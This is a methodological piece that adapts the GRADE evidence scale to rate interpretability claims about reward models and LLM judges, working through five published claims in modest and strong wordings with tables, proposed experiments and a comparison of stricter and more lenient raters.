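GRADE's method of subtracting for each problem is a reasonable base for rating claims about reward models because it counts separate problems and makes each step visible. It should be changed so that problems with the same cause count only once and a fatal flaw overrides everything else.

Evidence starts at high confidence if the experiment measured what the claim is about, such as a probe for a claim about presence or an ablation for a claim about an effect. Evidence for a claim about a mechanism starts at low confidence, even if it comes from an intervention. The rater then raises or lowers the confidence level.

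| Finding | Change |
|---|---|
| Serious risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision or reporting bias | Down one level for each separate problem |
| A very serious problem of the same kinds | Down two levels |
| The experiment did not measure the quantity in the claim | Straight to very low |
| The result depends on one set of prompts or one of several reasonable methods, and nobody has tried another | No higher than moderate |
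| Tests of necessity and sufficiency both succeed and rule out specific alternatives | Up one level, for mechanism claims |
| A method with different assumptions gives the same answer | Up one level |
| A prediction made in advance succeeds on new models or very different text | Up one level |

The rater can raise the evidence a level only if it started below high and has no serious problem. The rater does not raise the level for a result that beats random directions, or for a straight dose-response line at the last layer. If the evidence points against a claim, the rater grades the opposite claim. If several explanations fit equally well, the rater grades only what they have in common.

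The final level determines how firmly someone may state the claim, and the type of claim determines the verb.

| Level | Effect claim | Mechanism claim |
|---|---|---|
| High | Removing the direction changes the model's preferences | The model turns politeness into points through this route |
| Moderate | Removing the direction likely changes them | The model likely does so through this route |
| Low | Removing the direction may change them | The model may do so through this route |
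| Very low | It is very uncertain whether removing the direction changes them | It is very uncertain whether the model uses this route |

Presence is worded as "a probe can read this information from the activations," and contribution as "this component adds points to the score." "Encodes" is best avoided because readers disagree about how much it implies. A high grade for an effect never justifies wording it as a mechanism.

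Each grade should come with the models and kinds of text it covers, the reason for each upgrade or downgrade, and the experiment most likely to change it. In the invented study, removing the politeness direction "may" change the reward model's preferences in general conversation. The most useful next experiment would repeat the removal on ordinary chat prompts. If the removal still worked there, and the experiment showed that question type explained the smaller effect on the second set, both reasons for downgrading the evidence would disappear.

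## Five claims about reward models and judges, graded

Five published claims illustrate the adapted scale. Four concern a grader's internals. The fifth rests mostly on scores and controlled training and is included for comparison. Each claim has a modest wording, close to what the researchers measured, and a strong wording that a reader might take from a title or abstract.

These grades are worked examples, not a panel's published ratings, and another rater could reach different levels. A full GRADE rating would begin with a systematic search for studies, but each grade here rests mainly on one study.

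### Skywork's last three MLPs

The claim, worded modestly, is that the MLPs in Skywork's last few layers are among the largest direct contributors to its score on RewardBench pairs. Attribution measures direct contributions, so the evidence for this claim starts with a grade of high.

Imprecision is not a concern, because the layer 31 MLP was among the ten largest contributors for 199 of 200 helpfulness pairs (95 percent interval about 97 to 100 percent). The results are consistent, because the top-ten lists for any two of Nadaf's four categories shared at least nine components. On correctness pairs, however, the layer 28 MLP replaced layer 29 as the third most frequent contributor, so the modest wording is "last few" instead of "last three". The evidence is direct because the claim is about the model and benchmark that Nadaf tested. Selective reporting seems unlikely, since Nadaf's main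 result is that attribution is a poor guide to causal effects.

The main doubt is about risk of bias. Nadaf's library leaves out the final rescaling when it computes contributions. In Llama-based models, that step also multiplies each entry of the residual stream by its own learned factor, so leaving it out could change the ranking. Nobody has compared the two calculations, and a result that depends on an untested choice of method can be graded no higher than moderate on this scale, so the modestly worded claim gets moderate. Attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair, so repeating it on 200 pairs with the rescaling included would take just over half an hour on the same hardware. If the ranking held, the grade would rise to high.

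The strong version of the claim is that Skywork computes its preferences in its last three MLPs. This is a claim about mechanism, for which attribution evidence starts at a grade of very low. Nadaf also projected the residual stream after every layer onto the reward direction w. The gap between preferred and rejected answers reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the network. This fits the strong version, but earlier layers could also have computed the preference in directions orthogonal to w, with the last MLPs only converting it into a reward score.

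Patching might have distinguished between these explanations, but Nadaf patched one pair per category and may have missed the scoring token. The evidence for the strongly worded claim stays at very low, and the evidence for the opposite claim is also very low.

A better experiment would replace the outputs of the last three MLPs with their averages and then refit the scoring layer. If the refitted layer restored most of Skywork's preferences, the earlier layers must already have held the information. If it did not, the strong wording would be more plausible.

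### Removing a length direction

The modest version of the claim is that removing a length direction makes newer reward models less likely to score a short wrong answer above a wordy correct one in school mathematics. Fein and colleagues measured this effect directly, so the evidence starts at a grade of high.

The claim's grade drops one level because the results are inconsistent. The edit closed about three-quarters of the gap between short and wordy correct answers in three of the newer models, but only about a quarter in Skywork-Llama-8B. Nobody has explained the difference, and two of those three models were trained with the same procedure as Skywork-Llama-8B.

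The other criteria don't lower the grade further:

- **Risk of bias:** A language model wrote the wordy answers after a prompt asked it for more explanation and context, so the direction may represent more than length. This matters less for a claim about what the edit does to such answers.
- **Imprecision:** In the three models that responded well, accuracy on wordy answers rose by 8 to 19 percentage points, and all three gains were statistically significant.
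- **Indirectness:** The wording covers only wordy mathematics answers. When a small Llama model wrote ordinary mathematics answers, the newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length even before the edit (−0.024 to 0.030).
- **Reporting bias:** The researchers published their failures on sycophancy, and nothing suggests that they held back others on length.

The modest wording of the claim gets a final grade of moderate. The scale would not have allowed a higher grade anyway, because all the wordy answers came from one language model and one prompt. The most useful experiment would be to have a different language model write new wordy answers, check that the answers are correct, and test them on the same reward models. The experiment would raise the grade if it also explained the weak result in Skywork-Llama-8B.

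The evidence points against the strong claim that projecting out one direction removes length bias from reward models. After this edit, the newer models still chose the correct answer 3.0 to 6.4 points less often when it was wordy. On general requests, much of the relationship between length and score also remained, even when the researchers fitted a new direction to that kind of text. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same request fell only from 0.134 to 0.087.

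A rater therefore grades the opposite claim, that removing one direction leaves some length bias in some reward models. The evidence for this claim starts at high and drops to moderate for risk of bias. The rewriting may have introduced errors into the wordy answers, and longer answers to general requests may be better, so part of the remaining length effect could reflect real differences in quality. Removing more directions one at a time would show whether removing a few is enough to eliminate the bias.

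### A subspace for bias in LLM judges

The modest version of the claim is that adding a bias direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations changes the scores the model gives as a judge. Steering experiments measure this effect, so the evidence starts with a grade of high, and no criterion lowers it.

All six cues that Xu and colleagues tested gave the same result, with effects at least 5.9 times the average for random directions. They drew only five random directions per cue, but even the strongest had less than a third of the bias direction's effect. They steered unaltered answers from a separate test set, so the way they selected examples can't explain the result. They also reported the weaker results from other ways of computing each direction. The claim names the judge they steered, although it covers only one scoring instruction.

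The strong version of the claim is that scoring bias in LLM judges operates through a low-dimensional subspace. Steering evidence for a mechanism claim starts with a grade of low. Risk of bias lowers the grade to very low, because the researchers fitted the directions only to answers whose scores had moved by at least 2 points.

This claim already has the lowest grade, but it has several other problems. The researchers estimated that each bias occupies three to five directions, but they steered along only one at a time, so they never tested the subspace as a whole. Two families of methods for finding the direction produced directions with cosines of 0.55 to 0.65 between them. Xu and colleagues interpret this as agreement on a common axis, but two directions with a cosine of 0.6 share only 36 percent of their squared length.

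The main steering results also come from one judge. When the researchers mapped three judges' activations into a shared space, the directions for the same bias were similar but far from identical, with cosines of 0.47 to 0.62. The steering results cover six of the 14 combinations of bias and polarity, and the researchers chose those six because they had the strongest effects on scores.

To test the strong wording, a researcher could take every answer with an unfavourable reviewer note, including those whose score did not fall, and reset its activations along the three to five directions to their values from the run without the note. If most of the drop in score disappeared, and resetting a random subspace of the same size had little effect, this subspace would be necessary for the judge's bias. Running the test on two judges would also remove much of the indirectness.

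### Named safety features

The best-supported claim in *SAFER*, stated modestly, is that its sparse autoencoder features pick out training preference pairs that have an unusually large influence on a reward model's safety accuracy. The evidence starts with a grade of high because the researchers swapped the labels on those pairs and retrained the model.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, swapping 5 percent of labels cut safety accuracy to 75.14 percent when the pairs were chosen using the features and to 93.92 percent when they were chosen at random. Feature-based swaps had a larger effect than random swaps in both model sizes and at all four swap rates. The paper reports one training run per setting, but accuracy after random swaps varied by less than 1.4 points across the four rates, much less than the gap of almost 19 points between the two methods.

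The comparison is fair because each method swapped the same number of labels. It is also direct evidence for the claim, as long as the claim is limited to small models trained on this data. The tables cover every swap rate, including those with smaller effects, so they show no sign of selective reporting. But the result rests on one safety benchmark and one pool of preference data, which limits the grade for the modestly worded claim to moderate. Repeating the experiment with another benchmark and another pool could raise the grade to high.

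The strong version of the claim is that the 32 named features drive the reward model's safety judgments. The researchers found these features by comparing activations on preferred and rejected answers. This is a form of probing, so the evidence for an effect claim starts at "very low". The retraining experiment can't raise that grade because it changed the training data and didn't change the features in the original model.

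Better labels would not raise the grade either. GPT-4o and human raters gave identical safety-relevance ratings to more than 80 percent of 500 randomly chosen features. But the ratings don't distinguish features that respond to harmful content from features that respond to refusals, since either kind can be relevant to safety.

The decisive experiment, proposed earlier, is to remove the 32 features from the reward model and compare the effect with that of removing the best features of an autoencoder with random directions.

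### Values inherited from the base model

The modest version of the fifth claim is that using Llama instead of Gemma as the base model shifts a reward model's preferences towards agency words and away from communion words in one-word answers. Christian and colleagues changed the base model while keeping the preference data and settings the same, so the evidence starts with a grade of high.

The difference appeared consistently, with two datasets and in the ten open reward models. In the open models it was medium-sized (d of at least 0.40) and statistically significant. The researchers report one training run per setting, but the difference appeared in several settings. The base models differ in several ways, but this doesn't bias a claim about the choice between them. The researchers also report mixed results for other values, so there is no sign of selective reporting.

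The evidence is slightly indirect because they used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Full training might erase more of the base model's preferences. But the open models came from several developers and showed the same difference, so the modestly worded claim keeps its grade of high.

The stronger version of the claim, that reward models inherit their base models' values, covers more values, more models and longer answers than the narrower version, so its evidence grade drops to low.

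The claim loses one level for inconsistency. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based models ran in the same direction whether the question was about the greatest thing ever or the worst. If one family valued loyalty more, it should have ranked loyalty words higher than the other did for the greatest thing and lower for the worst. These results may therefore reflect a preference for certain words regardless of the question.

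The claim loses the other level for indirectness, because the controlled training used models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and the tests used mostly one-word answers. Earlier work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, which only slightly reduces this concern. The best next experiment would fully train reward models from several base families and compare their scores for complete answers that express opposing values.

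An even stronger claim would be that representations of value formed in pretraining persist inside the reward model and produce its scores. The evidence for it would be graded very low, because the researchers did not examine the model's internals.

### The grades side by side

| Wording | Start | What changed the level | Final level | Most useful experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1, modest:** Skywork's last few MLPs are among the largest direct contributors to its score | High | Untested choice of calculation | Moderate | Repeat attribution with the rescaling included |
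| **1, strong:** Skywork works out its preferences in its last three MLPs | Very low | Nothing | Very low | Average out those MLPs and refit the scoring layer |
| **2, modest:** Removing a length direction makes newer reward models less likely to reject wordy correct mathematics answers | High | Much weaker result in one model | Moderate | Test new, checked wordy answers from another language model |
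| **2, strong:** Removing one direction removes length bias from reward models | High, for the opposite claim | Possible flaws in the longer answers | Contradicted, with moderate certainty | Remove further directions one at a time |
| **3, modest:** Adding a bias direction changes Llama-3.1-8B's scores | High | Nothing | High | None needed for this wording |
| **3, strong:** Scoring bias in LLM judges runs through a low-dimensional subspace | Low | Directions fitted only to strong reactions | Very low | Reset the whole subspace on every answer with a note |
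| **4, modest:** Autoencoder features find training pairs that matter for safety | High | One benchmark and one pool of data | Moderate | Use another benchmark and another pool |
| **4, strong:** Named features drive a reward model's safety judgments | Very low | Nothing | Very low | Remove the features from the model |
| **5, modest:** The choice between Llama and Gemma shifts preferences between agency and communion words | High | Nothing | High | None needed for this wording |
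| **5, strong:** Reward models inherit their base models' values | High | Mixed results for other values; small models and short answers | Low | Fully train several base families and test complete answers |

The modest wordings are based on very different data, but their grades differ by only one level. On the same data, the strong wording of a claim is graded two or three levels lower than the modest one, or the evidence counts against the strong wording.

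How far the grade drops depends partly on how much the two wordings differ. More data of the same kind would often not change the grade. If Nadaf had run attribution on 20,000 pairs, the strong wording about Skywork would still be graded very low, and defending it would require a different experiment.

Only the fifth claim is graded above very low when worded strongly. It earns the higher grade because the researchers could change the suspected cause, the base model, and retrain with everything else the same, not because studying behaviour is always better than studying internals. The version of their claim that concerns internals gets the same grade as the strong claims about Skywork, judges and safety features.

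### A stricter and a more lenient rater

Raters could reasonably disagree about several of these grades. The modestly worded claim about length has a grade of moderate, but a stricter rater could grade it low and a more lenient one high.

| Judgment | Stricter rater | Original grade | More lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High | High |
| A language model rewrote the wordy answers | Down one level | No change | No change |
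| The edit did little in Skywork-Llama-8B | Down one level | Down one level | No change |
| All the wordy answers came from one source | Cap makes no difference | Cap makes no difference | No cap |
| Final level | Low | Moderate | High |

The stricter rater argues that the direction may represent a rewriting style instead of length. If so, the edit might not affect answers that are wordy for other reasons. The lenient rater replies that the claim is about what the edit does, whatever the direction represents. The lenient rater also counts the researchers' tests on RewardBench 2 and general requests as a second source of text, so the cap no longer applies. The stricter rater rejects this because neither test compared wordy and short versions of the same correct answer.

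New wordy answers from another source would probably settle this part of the dispute. Until then, the stricter rater's doubts also weaken the case against the strong wording. If the rewriting introduced errors, some wordy answers may have deserved the lower scores the reward models gave them, and the gap after the edit is weaker evidence of leftover bias.

More data might not settle the disagreement about Skywork-Llama-8B, because the raters apply different thresholds. The lenient rater asks only whether the edit helps at all, and the estimates suggest that it does in all four newer models. The stricter rater asks whether it helps by a similar amount in each, and it doesn't. They could resolve this by stating the threshold in the claim. If the claim said that the edit closes at least half of the gap in every newer model, both would have to count Skywork-Llama-8B against it.
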